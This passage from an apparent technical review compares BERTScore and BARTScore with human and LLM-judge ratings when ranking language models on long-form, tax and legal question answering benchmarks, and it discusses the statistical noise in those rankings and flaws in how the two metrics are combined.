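| Qwen2.5 | 0.508 (4=) | −4.555 (2) | 0.526 (3) | 0.407 (7) |
| InternLM2.5 | 0.513 (3) | −4.721 (5) | 0.520 (4) | 0.607 (1) |
| Grok 3 | 0.487 (7) | −4.675 (4) | 0.510 (5) | 0.541 (4) |
| YaYi2 | 0.508 (4=) | −4.999 (12) | 0.504 (6) | 0.346 (8) |
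| ChatGLM3 | 0.491 (6) | −4.926 (10) | 0.499 (7) | 0.283 (11) |
| DeepSeek-LLM | 0.480 (8) | −4.860 (6) | 0.497 (8) | 0.259 (13) |
| Yi | 0.479 (9) | −4.893 (7) | 0.495 (9) | 0.307 (10) |
| ChatGPT | 0.477 (10=) | −4.922 (9) | 0.492 (10) | 0.436 (6) |
| GPT-4o | 0.470 (12) | −4.895 (8) | 0.490 (11) | 0.556 (3) |

In this case, the weakest models raise the correlation between BERTScore and BARTScore. The same five models rank last on both metrics, in the same order, and removing them lowers the correlation from 0.87 to 0.68.

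YaYi2's rank changes the most between the two metrics. It is the only ranked model that its developers fine-tuned partly on tax data, and Hu and colleagues conclude from its poor overall result that such training doesn't guarantee good performance. On these questions, it scores level with Qwen2.5 and well above GPT-4o on BERTScore, but below both on BARTScore. The two metrics would therefore lead to different conclusions about whether tax training helps a model answer tax questions.

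Many of the gaps are too small to reliably tell the models apart. Suppose the difference between two models' BERTScores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 700 questions, the standard error of the average difference is $0.1/\sqrt{700}$, or about 0.004. The models in 8th to 10th place are 0.003 apart. Hu and colleagues average over five runs but don't report how much the scores varied.

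The exam column gives a rough outside check on the two metrics. BERTScore's ranking on the tax questions correlates with the exam ranking at 0.75 zero-shot and 0.64 one-shot, and BARTScore's at 0.84 and 0.86. BARTScore's closer match is unexpected, because it uses an English model and BERTScore uses a Chinese one. GPT-4o shows the disagreement most clearly, ranking third in the exam and 12th on BERTScore. Long answers would lower its BERTScore precision regardless of what it knew, because the references are one sentence long. BART's normal handling of figures may also help BARTScore, since tax answers are full of rates and thresholds. With 19 models, the zero-shot difference could easily be chance, and choosing an exam option is a different skill from writing an answer. These results are a reason to distrust BERTScore's order here, but hardly a reason to score Chinese with an English BART.

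### Reciting provisions

In this task the model gets the name of a law and an article number and must reproduce the article from memory. One item asks for Article 111 of the corporate income tax regulations, which lists six methods for pricing deals between related companies.

ERNIE-3.5 ranks first by a wide margin on both metrics. Zero-shot, it scores 0.721 on BERTScore and −3.869 on BARTScore, while second-place Grok 3 scores 0.537 and −4.991. The next 13 models score between 0.454 and 0.518 on BERTScore and between −5.331 and −5.044 on BARTScore. Within that group, GPT-4o is 12th on BERTScore and 8th on BARTScore, Qwen2.5 is 5th and 3rd, and Yi is 9th and 11th.

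Neither metric suits the task well. A recited provision should match the original text exactly, and counting the characters that differ would show how far off it is. A BERTScore of 0.48 could come from a loose paraphrase of the right article or a fluent version of the wrong one. Hu and colleagues don't give a baseline that would distinguish the two, such as the average score of a provision picked at random from the same law.

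The choice of prompt changed this ranking far more than the choice of metric. BERTScore's zero-shot and one-shot rankings for recitation correlate at only 0.35. Adding a single example moved InternLM2.5 from third place to last on BERTScore, from 0.518 to 0.074, and from fourth to last on BARTScore. A drop this large looks more like a fault in formatting or answer extraction. Hu and colleagues instead suggest that longer prompts overwhelmed some models or that these models follow instructions less well, but length can't be the reason here, because the one-shot recitation prompts average 207 characters.

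### Averaging the two metrics

For each free-text task, Hu and colleagues merge the metrics into one number between 0 and 1:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{BERTScore} + \frac{\text{BARTScore}+10}{10}\right)$$

ERNIE-3.5's zero-shot recitation score is (0.721 + 0.613)/2 = 0.667. The charts and summary tables use only $S$, so a reader who skips the appendix won't see that the metrics disagreed.

The difference between two models on $S$ is

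$$\Delta S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\Delta\text{BERTScore} + \frac{\Delta\text{BARTScore}}{10}\right)$$

so a BARTScore gap of 0.1 counts as much as a BERTScore gap of 0.01. Nothing about the metrics makes that the right rate. It follows from the arbitrary choice of −10 as the bottom of the scale.

When the two metrics disagree about which of two models is better, the combined score favors the model that leads on the metric with the larger gap after rescaling. On one-shot opinion summaries, GPT-4o leads ERNIE-3.5 by 0.015 on BERTScore and trails by 0.0047 on rescaled BARTScore, so its combined score is higher, at 0.671 to 0.666. On the zero-shot tax questions, GLM4 leads ERNIE-3.5 by 0.007 on BERTScore but trails by 0.052 on rescaled BARTScore, so ERNIE-3.5 ranks higher.

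Across a whole table, the metric with more spread-out scores will more often have the larger gap between two models. On one-shot opinion summaries, the standard deviation across the 19 models is 0.26 for BERTScore and 0.12 for rescaled BARTScore, so BERTScore has about twice the influence on an average that appears to weight them equally. On the zero-shot tax questions, the standard deviations are nearly equal, at 0.065 and 0.062, but Gemma's broken outputs account for much of both. Without Gemma, they are 0.040 and 0.033. The metrics order 21 pairs of models differently on those questions, and the combined score agrees with BERTScore on 15 of them. The combined ranking has a correlation of 0.98 with BERTScore's ranking and 0.93 with BARTScore's.

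An evaluator who wants a single number could divide each metric's scores by their standard deviation before averaging, which gives the metrics equal weight. But the standard deviations depend on which models are compared, so one broken model could change the scaling. Publishing both metrics in separate columns avoids this problem.

The formula also gives points to failed outputs. Zero-shot, Gemma gets 0.257 on tax questions, 0.253 on message-board questions and 0.213 on opinion summaries, although its outputs were probably not answers. Hu and colleagues average these scores with those from seven other datasets, including the exam questions, to measure how well a model applies tax knowledge. The three scores make up 57% of Gemma's total on that measure. A failed model gets zero on tasks scored for exact matches but still earns points on free-text tasks, which narrows the gap between it and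 a working model.

The paper also bases an argument on small shifts in rank. Hu and colleagues compare their ranking with that of TaxBen, a 2025 benchmark by some of the same researchers that tests question answering, text generation, classification and numerical reasoning separately. ERNIE-3.5, Grok 3 and ChatGPT come first, second and third on both. Hu and colleagues say that TaxBen inflates the rank of other models, such as ChatGLM3, which falls from 8th on TaxBen to 12th on their benchmark, and Atom, which falls from 10th to 11th. But a single added example can move a model by 16 places, so Atom's one-place drop means nothing and ChatGLM3's four-place drop is only slightly better evidence.

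### The missing comparison with people

Hu and colleagues did not compare either metric with human ratings of the 19 models' answers. They acknowledge in their limitations that automatic similarity scores may not match human judgement, because people also consider relevance, accuracy and whether an answer suits its context.

Hu and colleagues did collect human ratings, but used them to choose the prompts. Ten students scored sample responses from 0 to 3 for accuracy, naturalness and informativeness, and the prompts that averaged above 2 were kept. Agreement between raters was high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect). Rating a few hundred of the models' answers the same way would have shown which metric to trust for YaYi2 or GPT-4o.

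In one published example, the task was to plan a shopkeeper's sales to stay under the value-added tax threshold. The response had the right idea but gave the yearly income after planning as 270,000 yuan, while the reference gives 246,000. It received 3 for both naturalness and informativeness but 1 for accuracy.

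## How the metrics compare with human ratings of long answers in general

The Chinese tax benchmark has scores from both metrics but no human ratings to check them against. Other researchers have collected such ratings, mostly for everyday questions from web forums and factual questions about Wikipedia topics. Nearly all of them tested BERTScore, but few also tested BARTScore.

### Choosing the better of two answers

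In the 2023 study by Xu and colleagues, 13 experts in seven fields made 260 choices between two answers to the same question. The questions came from two Reddit forums, and the answers averaged about 100 words. Each pair contained a popular human answer and either a less popular one or an answer by GPT-3. The researchers tested 12 metrics on these choices and on 3,349 choices by non-experts from two earlier projects. One project evaluated WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searches the web, and the other HURDLES, an academic question-answering system.

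The table shows how often each metric gave the higher score to the answer that people preferred. Guessing would score 0.50. The last column shows the result of always picking the longer answer.

| What people judged | Pairs | BERTScore | BARTScore | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (experts) | 129 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Overall quality, two WebGPT answers | 1,923 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
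| Overall quality, two HURDLES answers | 370 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Coherence, two HURDLES answers | 194 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Factuality, two HURDLES answers | 169 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Factuality, human answer against HURDLES | 151 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

On the expert pairs, both metrics did worse than picking the longer answer. Experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time. Across all 2,293 pairs of two model answers, BERTScore was right 53% of the time and BARTScore 50%. BERTScore tracked coherence fairly well when both answers came from HURDLES, but its accuracy fell to 39% when a human wrote one of them. On factuality, raters preferred the human answer to the HURDLES answer in 95% of pairs, and BERTScore matched their preference in only 39%.

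Xu and colleagues gave BERTScore reference answers, which were other Reddit users' answers to the same question, but ran BARTScore on the question and answer alone. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well BARTScore compares an answer with a reference. There are also too few expert results to show a difference between the two metrics. BERTScore's 0.57 is based on 109 pairs, because the history questions had no reference answer, and has a standard error of about 0.05.

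In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) addressed the weak references by having experts check that each one covered the key points. Their 1,618 questions, in English and Chinese, came from Reddit and exams. Ten annotators with relevant training compared 7,323 pairs of answers, looking for the reference's key points in each answer and choosing the more complete one or declaring a tie. Two annotators judged each pair, and their Cohen's kappa was about 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement.

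BERTScore's accuracy was only 54.1% in English and 52.4% in Chinese, although this design should suit it, since the raters also judged answers by how well they matched a reference. Three other annotators with doctorates reached 83.3% and 76.5%. Because BERTScore almost never produces a tie, the fair comparison is a guess between the two answers, which would be right at most half the time. Fan and colleagues suggest that answers on the same topic share many words and that length dilutes the information that matters.

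The pairs were also deliberately chosen to be hard to judge. The human answers had similar votes or exam marks, and the model answers came from Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, which were about equally good. LLM judges did poorly too, with GPT-5 averaging 62.5% accuracy over the two languages. Always picking the longer answer was right 42.8% of the time in English, compared with 68% for Xu and colleagues' expert judgments, so length isn't a dependable substitute either.

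An accuracy of 54% is too low to rank similar models with a few hundred questions. Suppose people prefer model K's answer to model L's on 60% of questions, and the metric agrees with them on 54% of questions, whichever model wrote the better answer. The metric then prefers K on

$$0.60 \times 0.54 + 0.40 \times 0.46 = 0.508$$

or 50.8% of questions. With 500 questions, the standard error of that share is 2.2 percentage points, so the metric would put K ahead only about 64% of the time. At 83% accuracy, the share would be 56.6%, and K would almost always come first. Average scores carry a little more information than counts of wins, but the problem is the same.

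### What preferences reward

A metric could agree with people's preferences and still be a poor guide to correctness. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million human choices between long answers from three existing datasets. Many of these choices are Reddit or Stack Exchange votes, where a later comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if it has more votes. The study measured what the choices depend on, but did not test BERTScore or BARTScore.

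The researchers scored both answers in 5,074 of these pairs on nine qualities and fitted a statistical model that predicts the preferred answer from the differences between the scores. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41). Factuality had a weight of 0.05, and relevance had a weight of −0.31. The fitted model predicted 68% of the choices in a held-out test set, and GPT-4o predicted 69%.

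Readers may care about errors more than the small weight on factuality suggests, because the scores have different ranges and a program checked the facts, so its mistakes may have hidden part of the effect. The small weight is also consistent with forum readers being unable to spot some errors. Someone who asks whether a trader must register for sales tax can tell that Answer B is clear and complete, but not that its threshold of 90,000 is wrong. An evaluator who cares about correctness therefore needs ratings of it from people who can judge it.

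### Rating correctness

Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, had people rate 2,079 answers from seven models for correctness and informativeness. The questions came from ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), ANTIQUE (open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers) and WikiEval (factual questions based on recent Wikipedia pages). The table gives Spearman correlations between automatic scores and the human ratings. The "within models" columns average the seven models' individual correlations. The other columns show the paper's overall figure, which is probably the correlation across all answers pooled together, since it differs from that average. The judge is GPT-4o with detailed instructions.

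| Question set | Answers | BERTScore, within models | BERTScore, overall | Judge, within models | Judge, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 343 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| ANTIQUE | 1,386 | 0.02 | −0.24 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| WikiEval | 350 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

BERTScore got its best result on WikiEval, slightly ahead of the judge. WikiEval's questions have definite answers, so a good answer has to resemble the reference. ROUGE did as well as BERTScore there (0.56).

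The ANTIQUE results are worrying for anyone ranking models. Among answers by the same model, BERTScore is almost unrelated to the human ratings, and the correlation becomes negative when differences between models are included. If the overall figures do pool all answers, BERTScore tended to give lower scores to the models that people rated higher, like Metric Y in the first section's invented table.

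Length probably explains much of this. When Xian and colleagues sorted the answers into five groups by length, BERTScore fell as answers got longer, while human ratings on ANTIQUE tended to rise. BERTScore also varied with how rare an answer's words were, although human ratings on ANTIQUE and WikiEval had no clear link to rarity. All the metrics, including the LLM judges, did worse on questions that call for evidence or personal experience. The LLM judges also had biases, such as favoring answers written by the same model.

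*RECOM* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended Reddit questions, recommends reporting the differences between models after controlling for answer length. This is sensible if length is unrelated to quality, but on ANTIQUE, where people rated longer answers somewhat higher, it would also remove some real differences in quality.

A smaller study, *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering* (da Rocha Junqueira and Moreira, 2026), found the same kind of reversal in Portuguese. Native speakers rated four models' answers to 50 questions about the ocean and climate, with three raters per answer. BERTScore's F1 had a correlation of 0.03 with correctness. It ranked GPT-4o first and Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, last, but the raters gave Sabiá-3 the highest average for correctness (4.74 out of 5) and GPT-4o the third highest (4.57).

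This is weak evidence about long answers, because the prompt asked for one short sentence. The raters also agreed only slightly to moderately, and nearly all the answers were good, which left few differences in quality for any metric to detect. Sabiá-3 often wrote more than the prompt asked for, and the raters may have rewarded the extra detail on every criterion, including correctness. If so, BERTScore's low score for Sabiá-3 partly reflects extra length that the raters didn't penalize.

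### Correct but missing from the reference

Even a perfect comparison with the reference wouldn't measure correctness. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) separates two standards. Under reference faithfulness, an answer fails if it makes any claim that the reference doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific claim that is untrue. If a model adds a correct filing deadline to the sales tax answer and the reference doesn't include it, the answer passes on correctness but fails on faithfulness. BERTScore's precision would fall by about the same amount whether the deadline was right or wrong.

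Valjakka and colleagues labelled whether 900 answers by three models to 300 general-knowledge questions were factually correct. One annotator labelled all the answers, looking things up when the reference wasn't enough to decide, and a second labelled 300 of them. Their agreement was 0.81 by Cohen's kappa. The researchers then turned each metric into a yes-or-no test by choosing the cut-off that best fitted the human labels.

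BERTScore reached a kappa of 0.43 with human ratings. BARTScore reached 0.34 when it predicted the answer from the reference and 0.41 when it predicted the reference from the answer. Changing BARTScore's direction therefore made more difference (0.07) than switching from its better version to BERTScore (0.02). All three figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same answers they tested them on. The reference answers were short, so the study doesn't show how either metric handles a reference of several paragraphs.

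### A favourable result for BERTScore

Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They tested models on 20 kinds of task, with 15 examples of each, and three raters scored every output for correctness from 1 to 3. On the English tasks the paper classes as long-answer, BERTScore scored 0.54 against the human ratings, compared with 0.48 for ROUGE, 0.58 for GPT-4 as a judge with reference answers, and 0.50 for GPT-4 without them.

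These figures are pairwise accuracies, but unlike those of Xu and colleagues, they include ties. A metric is correct on a pair of outputs if it ranks them as people did, including when people rated them the same. BERTScore rarely gives two outputs exactly the same score, so Doostmohammadi and colleagues treated any difference below 0.133 as a tie, because that threshold best matched the human ratings. For example, scores of 0.80 and 0.70 would be a tie, but scores of 0.80 and 0.60 would not.

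People gave the same rating to about 56% of pairs across all the English tasks, so a metric that called every pair a tie would score about 0.56 on this measure. The paper doesn't give the share of ties for the long-answer tasks alone, but 0.54 and 0.58 may both be close to what such a metric would score there. BERTScore's rank correlation is better evidence in its favour. Its Spearman coefficient on the long-answer tasks was 0.45, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4 with references, 0.37 for ROUGE and 0.34 for GPT-4 without references.

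BERTScore probably did better here than in Xu and colleagues' study because the task was easier. The "long" outputs were titles of under forty words, reworded questions and single sentences, which are close to the texts that BERTScore's developers tested it on. The models were also weak, with average correctness between 35 and 47 on a scale of 0 to 100, so many outputs were plainly wrong, whereas the experts in Xu and colleagues' study compared mostly reasonable answers. The raters here scored correctness and could see the reference, while those experts chose whichever answer they thought better overall. The result supports using BERTScore on one-sentence outputs but is weak evidence for using it on a 300-word explanation.

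### Consistency with a source

Older research asks people whether a text agrees with a source document, such as the article it summarizes. *TRUE* (2022) combined 11 datasets of this kind, covering summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrases, and tested 12 metrics on them. Each text had a yes-or-no human label for consistency. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

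The evaluation included both metrics, with the source in place of a reference. BERTScore used precision and the recommended DeBERTa encoder, and BARTScore used the paraphrase version. Models trained to decide whether one text follows from another did significantly better, as did methods that generate questions from the evaluated text and check whether the source gives the same answers. Every approach had difficulty with long inputs.

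How BERTScore and BARTScore compare in this research depends on the data. *BUMP* (2022) reproduces *TRUE*'s results for 235 summaries of news articles, in which BARTScore came third of seven metrics and BERTScore sixth. But on *BUMP*'s own data, pairs of summaries that differ by a single error, the metrics ranked very differently. *LongDocFACTScore* (2023) tested metrics on summaries of long documents. BARTScore had a reasonable correlation with human ratings of consistency even though it cut off the source, but BERTScore and ROUGE did best among the existing metrics, and none did well. A version of BARTScore extended to cover the whole document beat them all, so the input limit partly explains BARTScore's weaker results.

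Consistency with a source is also a narrower standard than correctness. *TRUE* counts a text as inconsistent if it adds a true fact that the source lacks. The same rule applies when an evaluator uses a reference answer as the source.

### Whether either metric is ahead

Neither metric has a clear lead on long answers. The best evidence for BARTScore comes from summaries and translations. Yuan and colleagues found, for example, that it stayed ahead of BERTScore when they compared only the best translation systems, which are the hardest to tell apart. BERTScore was slightly ahead on Valjakka and colleagues' factual labels. The most useful comparison would run both metrics with reference answers on paragraph-length answers that people had rated, but none of these studies did this.

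ROUGE, which takes less compute than BERTScore, often did about as well. It came within two percentage points of BERTScore on Xu and colleagues' expert pairs and on the *LFQA-E* average, and matched it on WikiEval. An evaluator who reports BERTScore for long answers should therefore also report ROUGE and average length, since BERTScore adds little if either one ranks the models the same way.

Most of the models in these studies are also old, including GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and the 7- to 13-billion-parameter Llama models. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so differences between their answers are probably harder for either metric to detect.

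## How the metrics compare with experts on legal and tax answers

One legal study nearly makes the comparison missing from the general studies, and it finds that both metrics agree only weakly with lawyers' ratings. The other legal studies mostly test BERTScore alone, but several compare many models, so they show more about rankings. There is much less evidence on tax answers.

### Both metrics against lawyers' ratings

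Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, tested the metrics on two sets of questions about contracts, such as what the payment terms are. The first set came from their own collection of nine contract types, including leases and non-disclosure agreements, with reference answers by subject experts. The paper gives the size of this set as 1,000 in one place and 959 in another, but its p-values are consistent with 870 answers. The second set had 150 questions about 12 contracts from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers, which run from one sentence to a short paragraph in the published examples. It made so few mistakes on LegalBench that the researchers added 20 wrong or partly wrong answers by hand.

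Legal experts scored every answer from 1 to 5 for correctness and for relevance. The relevance score also accounted for omissions, so it combines relevance and completeness as defined earlier. The table shows Pearson correlations between each metric's scores and the experts' scores. The 95% intervals in brackets are estimates based on the number of answers.

| | BERTScore | BARTScore | Best word-counting metric | LeMAJ |
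|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, own contracts (870) | 0.164 (0.10 to 0.23) | 0.074 (0.01 to 0.14) | 0.139 | 0.259 (0.20 to 0.32) |
| Correctness, LegalBench (170) | 0.128 (−0.02 to 0.27) | 0.201 (0.05 to 0.34) | 0.203 | 0.700 (0.61 to 0.77) |
| Relevance, own contracts (870) | 0.174 (0.11 to 0.24) | 0.105 (0.04 to 0.17) | 0.133 | 0.370 (0.31 to 0.43) |
| Relevance, LegalBench (170) | 0.055 (−0.10 to 0.20) | 0.205 (0.06 to 0.34) | 0.248 | 0.354 (0.21 to 0.48) |

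For both correctness and relevance, BERTScore correlated better with the lawyers' scores on the researchers' own contracts, and BARTScore correlated better on LegalBench. With only 170 answers, BARTScore's lead on LegalBench could easily be chance. BERTScore's lead in correctness on the larger set of contracts is 0.09, with a standard error of at most about 0.05, so it is less likely to be chance. But neither lead matters much in practice. With a correlation of 0.164, BERTScore accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the lawyers' scores, and versions of BLEU and ROUGE did about as well as the better of the two metrics.

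The paper doesn't specify BARTScore's direction or the version of BART, and either could change the BARTScore figures. One model wrote nearly all the answers, so these answer-level correlations don't show whether either metric would rank several models as lawyers would.

### Why mostly correct answers lower the correlation

Typically more than 90% of the answers were fully correct, so the lawyers gave most of them the same top score. BERTScore still scored those answers differently because their wording differed, and these differences can't correlate with the lawyers' identical ratings.

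How much this lowers a correlation can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers is wrong, the lawyers only distinguish right from wrong, and a metric's scores follow a bell curve. Suppose also that the metric scores every wrong answer below every right one. Its Pearson correlation with the lawyers' ratings is then

$$r_{\max} = \frac{\varphi(z_p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $z_p$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area below it, and $\varphi(z_p)$ is the height of the curve there. With half the answers wrong, the maximum is 0.80. With 10% wrong it is 0.59, and with 5% wrong it is 0.47. A correlation of 0.164 is therefore less poor than it looks, but it is still only about a quarter of what a metric with a perfect order would get.

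The lawyers' disagreement with each other also limits how high a metric's correlation with their scores can be. Two of them scored the 150 original LegalBench answers on the five-point scale, and they gave the same score 77% of the time for correctness and 53% for relevance. On each measure, at least one of them must have given full marks to fewer than 90% of the answers, because otherwise they would have agreed on at least 80%.

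### The claim-by-claim method

Enguehard and colleagues propose LeMAJ, a method that imitates how lawyers check each other's work. They asked four lawyers to describe their process. One lawyer compares each sentence of an answer with the matching part of the contract. Another lists the elements the answer should contain, such as five exceptions, and checks that all of them are there.

LeMAJ has a language model do the same. The model reads the contract, the question and the answer, and splits the answer into self-contained claims. It tags each claim as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important point the answer left out as a missing claim. No reference answer is needed. With $C$ correct, $I$ incorrect, $R$ irrelevant and $M$ missing claims, the scores are

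$$\text{Correctness} = \frac{C}{C+I} \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{C}{C+R} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{C}{C+M}$$

and relevance is the F1 of precision and recall. In one published example, an answer about payment terms has two correct claims and one irrelevant one, and it leaves out that the supplier may suspend services if the customer pays late. Its correctness is 1, and its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67.

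Answer B on sales tax contains two claims, a false threshold and a true statement about sales abroad. If the model identifies the threshold as false, the answer's correctness is 0.5, however closely its wording follows the reference.

LeMAJ had the highest correlation in all four rows of the table, but its lead on correctness is less secure than it looks from the 0.700 on LegalBench. If more than 90% of the 150 original answers were fully correct, fewer than 15 contained an error, so the researchers had planted more than half of the errors in that set. On the researchers' own contracts, which had no planted errors, LeMAJ's correlation was 0.259, and its interval slightly overlaps BERTScore's. LeMAJ matched the lawyers' correctness score on 95% of those answers, but a program that gave every answer full marks would have matched on about 90%.

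Errors were rare, which explains some of the difficulty. In a reference set of 2,144 claims, the lawyers tagged 24 as incorrect and 857 as missing. Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model tested as a cheaper judge, tagged no claims as incorrect until the researchers changed its prompt or trained it further. Off-the-shelf LLM judges from DeepEval, an open-source evaluation package, did no better than the older metrics. They used the contract but no reference, and their correlations with the lawyers' correctness scores were 0.08 on the researchers' own contracts and about zero on LegalBench.

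Six of the eleven authors worked at Robin AI, a company that sells AI tools for legal work, and the other five at Amazon Web Services. The paper presents LeMAJ partly as a way to save lawyers' time, so its authors had a commercial interest in LeMAJ beating the other metrics, but not in how BERTScore compared with BARTScore.

### Ranking 15 models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 models on 1,042 questions from ten areas of law, including tax. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions and reference answers, and three legal specialists reviewed them. There are 305 multiple-choice questions and 737 free-text questions. Most of the free-text questions require answers of up to 150 words, and 55 are case problems with answers of about 300 words.

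The benchmark scores the free-text answers with BERTScore's F1 and the correctness measure from the RAGAS toolkit. For the RAGAS measure, two LLM judges, GLM 5.2 and GPT-4.1, compare the facts in each answer with those in the reference. This comparison makes up three quarters of the RAGAS score, and the similarity of the two texts' embeddings makes up the rest. The table shows nine of the 15 models, with ranks among all 15 in brackets.

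| Model | BERTScore | Judged correctness | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.717 (1) | 0.451 (1) | 0.859 (3) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.712 (3=) | 0.447 (2) | 0.905 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.714 (2) | 0.428 (3) | 0.869 (2) |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.708 (9) | 0.389 (5) | 0.856 (4) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.703 (13) | 0.354 (9) | 0.754 (7) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.699 (15) | 0.352 (10) | 0.662 (13) |
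| Qwen3 235B | 0.712 (3=) | 0.342 (11) | 0.708 (10) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.712 (3=) | 0.340 (12) | 0.672 (12) |
| Nova Lite 1.0 | 0.700 (14) | 0.309 (15) | 0.584 (14) |

Across the 15 models, BERTScore ranges only from 0.699 to 0.717, while judged correctness ranges from 0.309 to 0.451. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.68. Of the 105 pairs of models, BERTScore orders 78 as the judges do, reverses 21, and ties six. With only 15 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.9.

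Multiple-choice accuracy, which can be computed without either metric, has a correlation of 0.94 with judged correctness, and average answer length has a correlation of 0.78. Ranking these models by answer length would have matched the judges better than ranking them by BERTScore, although the judges' score may itself favor long answers because it gives credit for every additional correct fact.

Qwen2.5 72B and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same BERTScore to three decimals, but Qwen answered 67% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and Gemini answered 91%. Choosing between them by BERTScore could mean picking the model that did much worse on those questions. Qwen also wrote the shortest answers, averaging 72 words, which may have raised its BERTScore precision against short references.

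The differences in BERTScore are also close to the noise. Under the same assumption as for the Chinese tax questions, the standard error of the difference between two models over 737 questions is about 0.004, so two models must score at least 0.007 apart to be distinguished with any confidence. Nine of the 15 models score between 0.705 and 0.712, including the second-best and the second-worst on judged correctness.

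The benchmark also tracked citations of the wrong law or article, an error that matters a great deal to lawyers. On 350 of the free-text questions, another LLM judge checked 5,140 citations and found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to the wrong provision and 1.6% pointed to one that doesn't exist. GPT-5.4 cited correctly 90.3% of the time and NVIDIA's Nemotron 49B 23.1% of the time, but their BERTScores were close, at 0.717 and 0.704.

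### How far experts confirm the judges

The correlation of 0.68 is between BERTScore and LLM judges, so it is only as reliable as the judges. Manrique and colleagues checked the judges in two steps.

The other judge, which checked the citations, was first built on GPT-5.4. It splits each reference answer into separate ideas and marks the essential ones. It then records which ideas each model's answer covers or contradicts, and scores the answer from 1 to 5 for legal adequacy. Its ranking of the 15 models had a correlation of 0.97 with the RAGAS ranking, although the two agreed much less on individual answers (0.56).

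A legal expert scored 323 of the judged answers without seeing the judge's score or the model's name, while two students verified the citations. The judge's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.88 with the expert team's. On individual answers, the judge's score was within one point of the experts' 83% of the time. The judge was about half a point stricter on average, and it rated 8.8% of the answers as useful to a practising lawyer, while the experts rated 41.8% as useful. Its scores are therefore fairly reliable for ranking the models but a poor measure of how good they are. The judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the ranked models, but it scored its own answers further below the experts' scores (0.70 points) than it did the other models' answers (0.48).

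The check covers about 21 answers per model. Manrique and colleagues report that the experts' ranking of the models also agrees with the RAGAS ranking (correlation of at least 0.88), but they don't compare BERTScore with the experts' scores.

LLM judges do not always agree with experts. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025), three licensed lawyers and an LLM judge rated four models' answers to 250 real questions from a Bangladeshi legal advice group. The lawyers rated OpenAI's model significantly better than the others, but the LLM judge's ratings showed no difference.

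### German exam answers

BERTScore can also rank models well. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on German law, using 581 exam cases from a law students' journal, 15 new exam cases, and 531 short questions on legal principles, each with a yes or no answer and a reason. GPT-5.4-mini graded every exam solution against a reference solution on a 100-point scheme modelled on German law exams, and used a shorter scheme for the questions on principles.

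The table compares BERTScore and ROUGE with that judge. The answer-level figures are Pearson correlations over all the models' answers, and the model-level figures are Spearman correlations over the 12 models. The last figure is calculated from the published averages.

| Question set | Answers | ROUGE, answer level | BERTScore, answer level | BERTScore, model level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal exam cases | 6,959 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
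| New exam cases | 180 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Short questions on principles | 6,365 | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.03 |

On the journal cases, BERTScore ranked the models almost exactly as the judge did, although ROUGE agreed better with the judge on single answers. The models' average grades on these cases ranged from 36 to 62 points. The weaker models often wrote much shorter solutions, but length alone gives a correlation of only 0.71 with the judge's ranking, so BERTScore reflected more than length. Nagl and colleagues point out that German exam solutions follow a fixed pattern. The writer states the rule to be tested, defines its elements, applies them to the facts and concludes. A good solution therefore shares many phrases with the reference.

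Average solution length in these cases ranged from about 700 to 2,800 words across models. Unless the researchers split the texts, an encoder with the usual 512-token limit would have processed only the opening of each solution. In that case, the high correlation may mean that stronger models also write better openings.

BERTScore did not rank the models usefully on the short questions. Its averages ranged from 0.220 to 0.254, and its order of the models was unrelated to the judge's. It also had little relation to the share of correct yes-or-no decisions (a correlation of 0.09), which a program can check without a judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote the longest answers (167 words on average), ranked third with the judge and third on correct decisions, but last on BERTScore. Llama 4 ranked first on BERTScore and ninth with the judge. Long answers from strong models also hurt BERTScore's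 ranking on the Yahoo! questions that Xian and colleagues tested.

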